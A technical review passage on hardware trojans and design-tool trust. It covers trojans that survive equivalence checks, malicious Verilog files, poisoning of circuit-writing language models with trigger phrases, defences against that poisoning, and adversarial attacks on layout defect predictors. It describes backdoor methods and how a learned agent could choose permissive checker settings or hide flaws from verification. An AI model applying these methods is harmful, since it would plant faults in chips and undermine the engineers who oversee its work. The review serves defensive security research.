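The engineers must also trust the checker. A corrupted checker could report no differences whatever designs it was given, and simulating a single input could not confirm that report. Some solvers can write out their proof steps for a separate, much smaller program to check. Roy and colleagues note that an equivalence checker built on the open-source solver MiniSat takes only about 1,000 lines of C. They were considering a corrupted tool that uses such a checker to recognise its target, but a suspicious customer could write one too.

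An equivalence checker compares only what circuits compute, so it would accept a replacement that computes the same thing but is less secure. Polian and colleagues give the example of a corrupted tool that replaces an encryption block with one that performs the same encryption but lacks protection against attackers who measure its power consumption.

Finally, the specification has to be complete. Engineers sometimes state that a circuit's output doesn't matter for certain inputs, called "don't cares", which leaves the synthesis tool free to choose whatever output makes the circuit smallest. RSA encryption, for example, always uses an odd key, so a designer might leave the output for an even key undefined. A trojan could then output the secret key whenever someone enters an even key. Fern (2017) studied trojans of this kind, which change a circuit's signals without violating any specified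 behaviour.

Design teams can largely close this gap. According to Basu and colleagues, RTL with don't cares is not standard commercial style, because its simulation can disagree with the finished gates. Lint tools can flag don't cares. The equivalence checker misses a trojan that exploits them only if someone has set it to accept any value there, so that setting deserves as much scrutiny as the circuit.

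### A trojan that passes a correct proof

*Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that a trojan can leave a circuit logically equivalent to the original even when the designers have specified every output.

Their method uses the fact that some combinations of signals inside a circuit can never occur. Take two internal signals $u$ and $v$ that are never both 1, because whatever makes one of them 1 makes the other 0. Let $O$ be the normal output and $k$ a bit of a secret key. The altered output is

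$$O_t = (u \land v \land k) \lor (\lnot(u \land v) \land O),$$

where $\lnot$ means "not". Since $u \land v$ is always 0, the formula reduces to $O_t = O$. The checker correctly reports that nothing has changed.

The key leaks only when the circuit malfunctions. Signals take time to travel through gates, so if an attacker speeds up the clock enough, one of the two signals may arrive late. The chip then briefly uses an old value of one signal with a new value of the other, which produces the normally impossible combination. The researchers tested this on an AES encryption engine in an FPGA. It worked correctly at 100 MHz. At 232 MHz, the most common value of each output byte was the matching byte of the key, and they recovered all 16 bytes. An attacker has to control the clock and read the outputs, so this mainly threatens devices that an attacker can get hold of, such as smart cards.

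Hu and colleagues also inserted trojans in 11 public test circuits, and all the altered versions passed equivalence checking. But optimisation often deleted the trojans because they are logically redundant. In the largest circuit, 915 of 1,947 trojans of the type described above remained after a light optimisation script, and 73 remained after a more intensive one. An open-source optimiser set to search thoroughly for redundant logic removed every trojan of this type from all 11 circuits, but left some of a second type in most of them. Trojans of the second type change internal signals when the output doesn't depend on them, so they can waste power or leak information through power use.

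A design team could use this by running a second vendor's optimiser on the netlist. The optimiser would have to run after the suspect tool's last change, and the team would then have to repeat the timing and other sign-off checks.

### Files that attack the tool

The tools also have ordinary software bugs. In *HeisenTrojans* (2023), Mavurapu, Shan and colleagues searched six open-source design tools for bugs that a malicious circuit file could exploit. They used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many randomly altered inputs to make it crash. They found 37 bugs and judged 12 exploitable. According to the abstract, 83% of the tools had an exploitable bug, which would be five of the six, but the detailed results show only four. The tests ran less than a quarter of each tool's code, so there are probably more bugs to find.

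The researchers then wrote a Verilog file that made one of the synthesis tools run code of their choosing, which printed a harmless message. The file describes a legitimate circuit, so no check on the circuit would flag it. An attacker could hide such a file in a licensed block and use it to take over a design computer, then replace tools or, as Polian and colleagues suggest, stop the verification software from running. Mavurapu and colleagues did not attempt such a takeover, and they did not test commercial tools, although they expect those to have similar bugs.

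Equivalence checking protects a design better if the checker runs on a different computer from the design tool, but the checker still has to read files from the design tool's suspect computer.

### Countermeasures

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and several proposals rely on this. In *Synthesis of trustable ICs using untrusted CAD tools*, Potkonjak (2010) proposed using untrusted tools for the difficult work of synthesis and very simple trusted tools, written by the designer, to check the results. The designer would specify the circuit so completely that the untrusted tool would have no room to add malicious circuitry.

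A specification that defined the output for every input would remove the undefined inputs that Fern studied, but it could require much more hardware. Basu and colleagues put the extra hardware for one countermeasure of this kind, which protects a circuit's undefined states, at around 90% and consider that unrealistic. Defining only the function would not stop the trojan that Hu and colleagues built. To stop it, the designer would also have to fix much of the arrangement of gates, which would leave the tool little to optimise.

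Basu and colleagues recommend buying design tools from one vendor and verification tools from another, since two vendors are unlikely to hide the same fault. They worry that when two tools disagree, nobody will know which to trust. That is a real problem for timing analysis, where each tool produces its own estimates. It matters much less for equivalence checking, because a checker that reports a difference must produce an input that shows it, and any simulator can test that input.

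Another approach is to judge the tool by its output. *EDA Tools Trust Evaluation Through Security Property Proofs* describes proving security properties of the netlist a tool produces, and reports a successful trial with Synopsys's Design Compiler on an AES encryption core. Such a proof is good evidence about that netlist but weak evidence about the tool, which might corrupt only certain designs. Basu and colleagues, for example, describe a tool that acts only when it recognises a target, such as the rounds of AES.

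Repeated runs have a well-studied precedent in software. To counter Thompson's attack, Wheeler compiled the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, then used the resulting compiler to compile the same source again (*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, 2005). The first result will usually differ from the suspect executable, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave the same way. The second result should therefore match the suspect executable bit for bit. In his later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler concludes that a match shows that the executable corresponds to its source if certain assumptions hold.

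A chip company could use this on an open-source design tool but not on a commercial one, because it does not have the commercial tool's source code. Rerunning a commercial tool from a fresh copy on a clean computer could expose an intruder's tampering, but not a trojan that the vendor ships to everyone. A second vendor's tool would produce a different netlist even with no attack, so engineers would have to compare the two netlists by function. If they trust the RTL, they could compare each netlist with it instead.

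### When the tool is a learned model

Equivalence checking works on a learned optimiser's netlist as it does on any other, but its proof still doesn't cover power consumption, timing or the type of trojan that Hu and colleagues built.

If a learned agent sets up the checks, it could choose the permissive setting that lets through the trojans Fern studied, or give the checker the wrong netlist. Engineers could choose the settings themselves and block the agent from changing them. They could also plant known errors, as Basu and colleagues suggest for model checkers, and count how many the agent reports. That would measure ordinary mistakes fairly well, but a model trained to overlook one pattern could report every planted error and still miss the trojan.

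Using different vendors protects less if their products rely on the same model. A conventional synthesis tool and a rival's checker usually have different code, but two vendors could build their agents on the same open model, or on models trained on much of the same text. A customer would have to ask which model each agent uses. An agent that reads suppliers' files also adds a route for the kind of attack that Mavurapu and colleagues described, because text hidden in a comment might influence a language model without exploiting any software bug.

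Wheeler's method has no practical equivalent for a trained model. The counterpart of the source code would be the training data and the training program, and repeating a large training run rarely produces identical weights. Even a perfect match would show only that the weights came from that data, which an attacker might have corrupted. Running the same model several times on the same task would not help much, because hidden behaviour in the weights would be present in every run.

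Potkonjak's proposal suits a learned optimiser because it requires no assumptions about how the untrusted tool works, but it is hard to apply to a generator. Specifying a circuit so completely that a model has no room to add anything is most of the work of writing the RTL. Arithmetic circuits are a partial exception, because a short, simple multiplier can serve as the trusted version of a fast, complicated one, although large multipliers are unusually difficult for solvers to compare. For most other circuits that a model writes, no trusted RTL exists, so the equivalence checker can only compare the netlist with the model's own code.

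## Can a language model that writes circuit code be poisoned to write trojans?

Researchers have poisoned language models to write harmful circuits when a request contains a particular word or phrase, and ordinary code otherwise. The largest model in the experiments on circuit code had 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. None of these experiments tested whether a trojan written this way would pass a chip company's full verification.

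### How poisoning works

Companies usually build an RTL-writing model by fine-tuning. They take a general model already trained on a huge amount of text and train it further on thousands of circuit descriptions, each paired with Verilog code that implements it. This makes the model more likely to answer a similar description with similar code.

An attacker poisons the model by adding or altering some of the pairs of requests and code used to train it. Suppose many of the requests are for a memory block. In most of these pairs the code is correct, but in a few the request includes the word "secure" and the code returns a wrong value from one address. The model learns both patterns, so it writes a correct memory for most users and a faulty one for anyone who asks for a "secure" memory. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a model backdoor.

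Researchers use "trigger" for two different things. One is the word or phrase in a request that makes the model write the trojan, which happens once, on a designer's computer. The other is the trojan's own trigger, which activates it later, inside the finished chip. "Trigger phrase" is a clearer name for the first.

Equivalence checking does not reveal a trojan that the model wrote into the RTL, because it compares the netlist with that same RTL. A comparison could reveal the trojan only if the team had a second description of the circuit that did not come from the model.

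### RTL-Breaker

Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this attack on models that write circuit code, in *RTL-Breaker*, presented at the design-automation conference DATE 2025. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model, on public Verilog code. Poisoned examples made up 4–5% of the training data, so a memory block, for example, had 95 clean examples and four or five poisoned ones. They also had another language model, GPT-3.5, write many variations of both kinds so that the fine-tuned model would learn to tell them apart.

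They ran five case studies of ten designs each, and put the trigger phrase in a different place each time.

| Where the trigger phrase appeared | Circuit | Harmful change | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request itself | 4-bit adder | Slower design, correct sums | None |
| A comment in the code | Priority encoder, which picks the most urgent signal | Wrong output | One pattern |
| The module's name | Arbiter, which shares out access to a resource | Always favours the same user | 1 pattern in 16 |
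| A signal's name | Queue that stores data in order | Fails to store one data value | 1 value in 256 |
| A common code construct | Memory | Returns a fixed wrong value | 1 address in 256 |

Mankali and colleagues report that the poisoned model wrote the extra memory logic "systematically and reliably", but they give no overall success rate. A later team, whose defence appears below, repeated the version of the attack triggered by the phrase in the request, using a 5% poisoning rate. The attack worked on 82–94% of requests from one set of problems, depending on the model.

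Mankali and colleagues tested whether poisoning harmed the model's ordinary work using VerilogEval, a public set of circuit-writing problems with automatic tests. The model wrote ten answers to each problem, and its pass@1 score was the average share that passed. The poisoned models' scores were 0.97 times the clean model's in the arbiter study and 0.95 times in the queue study.

The researchers correctly conclude that VerilogEval did not detect the harmful code, but the benchmark had little chance to do so. They note that its problems do not cover the rare words that make good trigger phrases, so the model was seldom prompted to write the harmful version. The result shows that a good benchmark score does not make a model trustworthy, but not that a designer who tested the finished memory would miss the fault.

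### Would the design team notice?

An engineer who tested that memory probably would find the fault. If a test reads 1,000 random addresses and checks every result, the chance that it never reads the bad one is

$$\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.02.$$

The test therefore has about a 98% chance of exposing the fault. A test of the arbiter could try all 16 patterns. The slow adder gives correct sums, so it would pass any test of its function. Timing analysis would flag it if it were too slow for the chip's clock, and otherwise it would do little harm.

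Mankali and colleagues concede that normal verification might catch their changes, especially if it compares the code with a reference model that the designers wrote themselves. They say an attacker would need a trojan with a much rarer trigger, and they call reusing a known one "arguably trivial", but they did not try it. *RTL-Breaker* therefore shows that a poisoned model will write chosen faults when cued, but not that the faults would reach a product.

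Producing stealthier trojans is probably not an attacker's main obstacle. Researchers already get language models to write trojans without poisoning them, simply by asking, usually to test detectors. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes a program whose trojans evaded one machine-learning detector 83% of the time, and a contest in which people with little hardware experience used language models to insert serious trojans. These results are useful to people who build detectors, but they also mean that an attacker needs less skill than before.

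A rare trigger hides a trojan from simulation, but someone reading the code of a short module may notice a comparison with a fixed value that nobody asked for. Engineers also measure which lines of code ran during testing. A harmful branch that never ran would appear as a gap, though this does not expose every form of trojan. Claims that poisoned code gets past human reviewers are common in this literature, but none of the four main experiments measured this with working engineers.

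These safeguards weaken when a language model writes more code than the team has time to read, or when it also writes the tests. None of the experiments let the poisoned model write the tests. A small reference model written by people, or at least by an unrelated language model, would be a much stronger check than more tests from the language model that wrote the code.

### Who could corrupt the data?

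The easiest way to poison such a model is to publish code, which anyone can do. Verilog models learn partly from public repositories, and good Verilog is scarce, so developers often assemble data quickly or generate it with another model. Outsiders who publish code usually can't control the requests that developers later pair with it, but they can choose the comments and names inside it. Removing all comments from the training data would leave the names in place and reduce the model's performance. When Mankali and colleagues removed the comments, the model's pass@1 score fell by a factor of 1.62.

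An employee or contractor could alter a company's private collection. A supplier that fine-tunes the model has the most control, because it chooses all the data and can test the backdoor before release. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) explains why design companies might still accept such a model. Confidentiality, cost and speed can stop them from sending designs to a large model in the cloud, and training a good model from scratch is difficult. They may then run a small model that someone else has fine-tuned, without being able to check its history.

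The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs seems to depend little on the size of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained general language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. When they fine-tuned existing models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

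Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, poisoned different shares of a circuit-code training set of about 12,000 pairs. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, or about 120, the attacks succeeded on 46% of requests that contained the trigger phrase. The success rate rose to 92% with 5% poisoned and 97% with 10%. Even 5% is only about 600 pairs, which one person could plausibly produce.

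Besides getting the poisoned examples into the training data, the attacker needs the right customer to use the trigger phrase. A common word such as "secure" would affect many customers, any of whom might find the trojan and expose the model. A very rare phrase avoids this but may never appear in the target's requests. The attacker must also be able to activate the trojan in the finished chip, unless it needs no activation. An insider or supplier who knows the target's habits is therefore a more credible attacker than a stranger who posts code online.

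### Three defences

Three defences published in 2026 act at different points. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) filters the training data and then rewords each request before it reaches the model. Yang and colleagues leave the poisoned model unchanged but alter how its output words are selected. *RTLGuard* retrains part of the model. In the table, attack success is the share of requests containing a trigger phrase for which the model wrote a trojan, and the pass rate is the model's pass@1 score on VerilogEval. "Before" means the poisoned model without the defence.

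| Defence | Model | Attack success, before → after | Pass rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTune | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94% → 33% | 37.1% → 37.1% |
| SafeTune | CodeLlama-13B | 96% → 37% | 32.6% → 32.0% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | CodeLlama-7B | 89% → 3% | 35.9% → 44.2% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 87% → 0% | 41.9% → 42.5% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92% → 3% | 45.9% → 44.7% |
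| RTLGuard | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91% → 16% | 19.2% → 45.5% |
| RTLGuard | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94% → 18% | 17.9% → 43.6% |
| RTLGuard | CodeV-R1 | 68% → 16% | 29.5% → 31.4% |
| RTLGuard | CodeLlama-13B | 93% → 18% | 21.2% → 40.4% |

The rows cannot be used to rank the defences, because each team built its own poisoned models and defined a successful attack in its own way. The pass rates may also overstate how well the models write code for new problems. Knechtel and colleagues cite evidence that most commercial models had already seen nearly all of VerilogEval during training, so the models may have memorized some answers.

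SafeTune starts with 70 known trojans in five kinds of circuit, including encryption engines and a small processor, and uses ChatGPT to expand them into 2,500 examples. One filter checks the code for trojan-like structure. Another scores the wording of each request, and SafeTune keeps the lowest-risk rewording for training.

Cleaning the data barely helped, lowering attack success only from 94% to 91% on the Qwen model and from 96% to 94% on CodeLlama. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, as Souly and colleagues found, a filter that misses even a modest number may leave enough to plant the backdoor. Rewording users' requests produced most of the reduction, and on its own cut the rates to 37% and 40%.

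The combined defence was still weak for the small processor, where 72% of attacks on the Qwen model succeeded. For RSA encryption circuits, 28% of attacks on Qwen succeeded with both the rewording and the filter, compared with 12% with the rewording alone. The 125 test requests covered five kinds of circuit, apparently 25 for each, so this difference is only four requests and may be chance.

Rewording can also fail because a careful paraphrase keeps the request's meaning, and the meaning may be what triggers the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to reword requests that contained the word "security", it sometimes chose "secure" or "safe", and the attack still worked on about half of the VerilogEval problems.

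Semantic Consensus Decoding is a defence that uses the difference between words in a prompt that affect what the circuit does and words that don't. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers will usually hide trigger phrases in words that don't, such as "secure" or "clean code", because changing a technical requirement, such as the number of bits, might make the circuit fail its tests.

1. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters shortens the request to its technical content. "Design a security 8-bit synchronous counter with clean code" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".
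2. Before writing each token (a word or part of one), the main model scores every token it could write next. It does this twice, once for the full request and once for the short one.
3. The program combines the two sets of scores:

$$s = s_{\text{short}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{short}})$$

Here $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets, and $\beta$ (1.5 by default) sets how strongly the defence reacts. If the two requests produce nearly the same scores, $D$ is close to 0 and the model follows the full request. If $D$ is 2, the factor $e^{-\beta D}$ is about 0.05, and the model mostly ignores the words that the small model removed.

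The paper also gives a proof that no trigger phrase can push the combined scores by more than $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25. The proof assumes that $D$ is about as large as the push, which is true only if the phrase changes most of the scores, because $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary. If a phrase raised the score of one token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, $D$ would be only $10/\sqrt{32{,}000} \approx 0.06$, and 92% of the push would remain. The evidence for the defence therefore comes from the experiments.

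The tests covered three attacks, whose trigger phrases were a nonsense token, an innocent sentence and a natural adjective. The defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 89% to 2.16% on VerilogEval. On ResBench, a second set of problems, the paper's main results give a rate of 1.39% with the defence, but its tests of different settings imply about 2.6% at the default. Code quality stayed about the same or improved in most cases. The defence runs the main model twice for every token, but generating 512 tokens took about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card.

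The trojan in these tests was only two lines of Verilog, which supposedly capture the circuit's input in a hidden register so that it can leak. As printed, the lines describe a wire that copies the input and stores nothing. They work as a marker of whether the backdoor fired, but they are weak evidence about real trojans. A lint tool would also normally warn about the unused signal. The program that counted successful attacks checked for specific patterns of this kind and could miss others.

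Yang and colleagues accept that the defence may fail if an attacker hides the trigger phrase in a technical requirement. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the module's name or its list of connections, so they did not test the *RTL-Breaker* attacks that used module and signal names. Giving the model only the name and connections, without the written request, stopped every attack, but the pass rate fell from 46% to 17%. The defence also needs the model's internal scores, so a customer who receives only finished text from a hosted model could not use it.

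RTLGuard is a defence for a company that has a suspect model and a few thousand pairs it trusts. The company first fine-tunes a small clean model, the "teacher", on the trusted pairs. It then trains the suspect model on the same pairs while pushing it to imitate the teacher's predictions and internal signals. The company discards the teacher afterwards. It doesn't need to know the trigger phrase.

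On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, further training on the trusted pairs alone cut attack success from 91% to 30%, and adding the teacher lowered it to 16%. Most of the remaining trojans changed the circuit's function. The defence was more effective at removing trojans that leaked information or disabled the circuit.

The attack was much cruder than *RTL-Breaker*. Of the 10,000 examples used to poison the models, 8,000 contained trojans. This damaged the models' ordinary work enough that a customer who ran a standard benchmark would have known something was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass rate fell from 32% to 19%. CodeV-R1, the best model at the start, fell from 57% to 29% and recovered only to 31% after the cure. A language model decided which outputs contained trojans. The researchers checked some of its decisions by hand and agreed with over 90% of them, so a difference of a few points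 between two trojan rates means little.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a study of data poisoning in language models generally, states that nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model. *RTLGuard* makes progress on this problem but does not solve it, because one trojan is enough to compromise a chip. If each request with the trigger phrase had a 16% chance of producing a trojan, independently of the others, ten such requests would have an 83% chance of producing at least one. At the 2.16% rate that Yang and colleagues report, the chance is still about 20%. These defences are worth using to lower the risk, but a team would still have to inspect the code as if the model were poisoned.

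### Would larger models be safer?

The experiments give little reason to expect that size alone protects a model from poisoning. Yang and colleagues poisoned Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and average attack success rose with size from 79% to 94%. Outside chip design, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoor planted only in a model's earliest training data survived later training on clean data, grew stronger from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and left ordinary test scores unchanged. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes backdoors that survived standard safety training.

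Backdoors may not last in large commercial models, which go through a great deal of further training. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether their own backdoors would survive a realistic version of that further training. They did poison GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, through its public fine-tuning service to make it obey harmful requests or switch languages, but they did not test circuit code.

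Engineers also use the strongest models differently. Most of the models in these experiments failed more than half of VerilogEval's problems on the first attempt, so nobody could safely use their code unchecked. A stronger model often works as an agent that runs tests and corrects its own code. This would probably remove a crude fault like the ones in *RTL-Breaker*, but it would not remove a trojan whose trigger the tests never reach. Engineers may also read a stronger model's code less carefully because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

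A large model is probably most exposed to poisoning at the last stage of training, when a vendor or customer fine-tunes it on a comparatively small collection of circuit code. Chip companies already take this step. Synopsys, for example, adapted an open Nvidia model for its verification agent. The vendor controls its fine-tuning data and can inspect it, unlike text from the open web. A company that keeps its fine-tuning pairs and records where each one came from could at least search them if a suspicious circuit turned up later.

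## Can the models that predict layout defects be fooled or poisoned?

Researchers have fooled and poisoned small research models that predict layout defects, causing them to pass flawed layouts as sound. The missed flaws add no circuitry, but the chip may print badly or fail early if nobody runs the full check.

### How a network learns to spot a bad pattern

Many chip features are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so they blur. A lithographic hotspot is a pattern that is likely to print badly when factory conditions vary slightly, even if it obeys the design rules.

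Factories distort the mask shapes in advance to offset the blur. They also add assist features, small bars that do not print but help the shapes beside them print accurately. Some hotspots remain, and the usual way to find them is to simulate how the layout will print, which takes a great deal of computing. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes calculations of this kind as "by far the largest workload in semiconductor manufacturing".

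A neural network can learn to predict the simulator's result in much less time than the simulation takes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, trained two such networks to detect layout defects.

1. They generated 10,403 layout clips, each 2 micrometres square. The clips contained vias, the vertical connections between wiring layers.
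2. They simulated how each clip would print and compared the printed edges of every via with the intended ones. If any measured point was more than 2 nanometres out of place, they labelled the clip a hotspot.
3. They compressed each clip. A clip has 4 million pixels, but the smaller network received only 12,800 numbers, which describe the coarse pattern in each of 400 squares.
4. They trained the networks on 8,000 clips and tested them on the rest. A network flags a clip when it puts the probability of a hotspot at 50% or more.

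Even with no attacker, the smaller, nine-layer network found only 71% of the hotspots, and the larger, 15-layer network found 72%. Each also wrongly flagged 28% of the clips that had no hotspots.

### Fooling a detector

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misjudges it. Liu and colleagues imagined a supplier who sells a ready-made layout block of poor quality. The buyer runs a detector over the block before paying, and the supplier wants the detector to miss the hotspots.

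With a photograph, an attacker can change every pixel by an invisible amount. A layout allows much less freedom, because each point either contains a shape or does not, and moving a via could break the circuit. The researchers therefore changed only the assist features, under four rules:

- They could add shapes only to the layer that holds assist features.
- Each addition had to be a rectangle 40 nanometres wide and 40 to 90 nanometres long.
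- Any two assist features had to be at least 40 nanometres apart.
- No addition could enter the forbidden zone, which extends 100 nanometres around each via.

The altered layout therefore still computed the same function and passed the design rules. The researchers allowed up to 20 additions per clip and attacked only hotspots that the detector had caught. They ran one version of the attack with access to the network's internal numbers and another with access only to its answers and how confident it was in them.

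An added assist feature might repair a hotspot instead of hiding it from the model, so they simulated the altered clips again. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of attacked hotspots that were still flawed but now passed the model's check.

| Detector | What the attacker could see | Detector fooled | Of these, still hotspots | Flaws hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
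| 9 layers | Everything | 99.7% | 84.4% | 84% |
| 15 layers | Everything | 85.5% | 77.4% | 66% |
| 9 layers | Answers only | 99.7% | 86.7% | 86% |
| 15 layers | Answers only | 93.3% | 77.9% | 73% |

The attacks added between four and eight assist features on average, covering at most 0.5% of the clip, though a single feature was sometimes enough to fool the network. Hiding the network's internal numbers from the attacker only slowed the attack, from 9 to 45 seconds per clip to about 6 to 11 minutes on a desktop computer.

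A detector that misses 28% of hotspots even without an attack is easy to fool, so the researchers also attacked a more accurate one, trained on layout clips from a 2012 contest. It caught 92.7% of hotspots and correctly passed 98.5% of clips without them. The attack fooled it on 127 of 164 hotspots (77%). But the researchers didn't have the simulation settings for those clips, so they couldn't confirm that the altered clips still contained hotspots.

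Xie and colleagues later tried the 2019 method on their own detector, using layouts from *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), and it succeeded only 17.1% of the time. They do not explain why the rate was so much lower, but their detector may have been harder to fool because it was trained on 34,356 clips, over four times as many as the 2019 networks. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would work on another detector.

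### Training a detector to resist

Liu and colleagues defended the smaller network by retraining it on attacks of their own. They altered the hotspots in its training data until the network no longer flagged them, simulated the altered clips, and added those that were still flawed to the training data, labelled as hotspots. The first round added 1,725 clips and lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 73.6%. The second added 2,141 more and lowered it to 37.2%. Accuracy on ordinary clips did not change.

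That is a large improvement, but 37.2% of the attacks still worked. The researchers measured it only with the faster attack, which tries a limited number of positions for each new shape. The slower search was at least as successful on both original networks, so an attacker who used it might succeed more often.

Xie and colleagues tried another defence, which penalises the network during training if its behaviour changes abruptly when the input changes slightly. It lowered the attack's success rate from 17.1% to 14.6% and slightly reduced the model's accuracy. The improvement is too small to recommend the method on its own.

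### Poisoning with correct labels

An attacker can also corrupt a detector during training. In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (2020) and *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (2021), Liu, Tan and colleagues examined the threat of a dishonest insider who supplies some of the training layouts.

Clean-label poisoning is harder to notice than the poisoning of code models, where a careful reader or a simulator could find the faulty circuits in the corrupted examples. In clean-label poisoning, every example carries a correct label. The insider chooses an unusual but legal shape and adds it only to clips that print well, so simulation will confirm that those clips are not hotspots. But because the shape never appears in a hotspot in the training data, the network learns to treat it as a sign of safety. Later, someone who knows about the shape can place it beside a real hotspot, and the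 detector will pass the hotspot. The detector still classifies ordinary clips accurately, so a normal accuracy test won't reveal the problem.

Inspecting the examples one at a time can't expose the attack, because each example is correct. The fault is a statistical link between the shape and the "safe" label across the whole collection. Xie and colleagues describe a defence that dilutes this link by adding varied training data.

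In the 2019 training data, about 35% of the clips were hotspots. Suppose an insider plants a shape in 200 clips of a similar collection, none of them hotspots. To dilute the shape's link to safe clips, the company makes 300 variants of those clips and simulates each one, and 175 turn out to be hotspots. Now 175 of the 500 clips with the shape are hotspots, which is again 35%, so the shape no longer predicts that a clip is safe. The company doesn't need to know which shape the insider chose if it makes variants of all its clips. It does have to run the extra simulations, and the variants have to keep the planted shape while changing whether the clip prints well.

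Insiders may get more opportunities to poison these models. Circuit layouts are confidential, so few developers can collect enough of them for training. Xie and colleagues describe research in which several companies train one model together, each using its own layouts and sending only the updated model to a central server. A dishonest participant could then poison the shared model with layouts that the others never see.

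### Congestion and timing predictors

Xie and colleagues attacked a congestion predictor by slightly altering one of its inputs, a map of the chip's clock wiring, and its prediction became almost meaningless. But a person could see the alteration, and because the attack changed the map directly, there is no guarantee that a real layout could produce it.

In *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, Holtz and Cheng (2024) moved at most 1% or 5% of the cells in processor designs of about 20,000 to 62,000 cells. Before drawing exact wires, a routing program divides the chip into tiles and plans which tiles each wire will cross. Each moved cell stayed within its own tile, which leaves that plan unchanged, so a good predictor's prediction should barely change either.

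An attack that moved 1% of the cells cut predicted congestion by 88%, both in networks that read the layout as an image and in networks that read it as a graph. Moving the same number of cells at random had little effect. A second version of the attack aimed to make the predicted map wrong, whether too high or too low. Both networks' scores for similarity to the true map fell from just over 0.8 to about 0.45, when a good predictor should score above 0.8.

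Training on attacked layouts helped here too. It kept the predicted congestion close to its original level, and with 1% of cells moved, the similarity scores were between 0.68 and 0.76, better than before but still below the threshold. The experiment has two other limits. The attacker knew everything about the network, and the stated rules did not forbid cells from overlapping, so some of the altered placements might have needed repair before use.

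An outsider would find this attack hard to carry out. Xie and colleagues point out that a hotspot detector may examine files from an untrusted supplier, while a congestion predictor is used within a company's own design flow. However, an ordinary optimiser could cause the same failure without an attacker. Holtz and Cheng's first attack searches for small moves that lower the predicted congestion. They also describe a placement method that computes how each cell's position affects the predicted congestion, so that a program can reduce it. Optimising for a low prediction may produce layouts that only look uncongested. Routing would later expose the mistake, because the wires would not fit.

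*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a general survey from 2026, reports that attackers can flip a graph network's prediction about one node with very few changes to the connections and features around it. This matters for chips because a netlist is a graph. But attackers have less freedom with a circuit than with a social network, because adding or removing a connection usually changes what the circuit computes, and equivalence checking would detect the change.

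Little work of this kind has followed. The published attacks on hotspot detectors date mostly from 2019 to 2021, and the one by Holtz and Cheng seems to be the latest on any layout predictor. Holtz and Cheng believed they were the first to study the question in chip design, five years after the hotspot attack, which suggests that the research is scattered. Published attacks on timing predictors are even harder to find. Recent work on hotspots has other aims, such as making a detector's predictions interpretable to engineers (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning*). That might make a false "safe" easier to question, but it is not a test against an attacker. It is unknown how well the predictors in current commercial tools would resist these attacks.

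### What a hidden flaw would cost

Hidden hotspots cost money by ruining chips. Suppose a layout contains 20 of them, and each ruins 1% of the chips, independently of the others. Only $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, of the chips would escape all 20, so the factory would lose almost one chip in five. Factory tests would catch many of the ruined chips, because those tests look for this kind of manufacturing defect. A via that prints slightly too small is worse, because it may pass the tests and fail after months of use.

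A supplier who planted such weak points on purpose would have built a crude trojan without a trigger, like a wire deliberately made too thin. It would be a poor attack, because the attacker could not choose when or in which chips it took effect, and low yield would lead the buyer to investigate. A more elaborate trojan gains nothing from a fooled hotspot detector, because its gates can be ordinary standard cells that print well, which the detector would not flag anyway.

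Full simulation before manufacture would expose most of the hidden hotspots, since Liu and colleagues used simulation to confirm that their altered clips were still flawed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, from Nvidia and the research institute Imec, write that the trillions of shapes in a modern chip's layout all go through physics-based simulation. If a given chip is fully simulated, a fooled detector mostly wastes effort. The buyer in the 2019 scenario would pay for a bad block and discover the flaws later, when repairs cost more.

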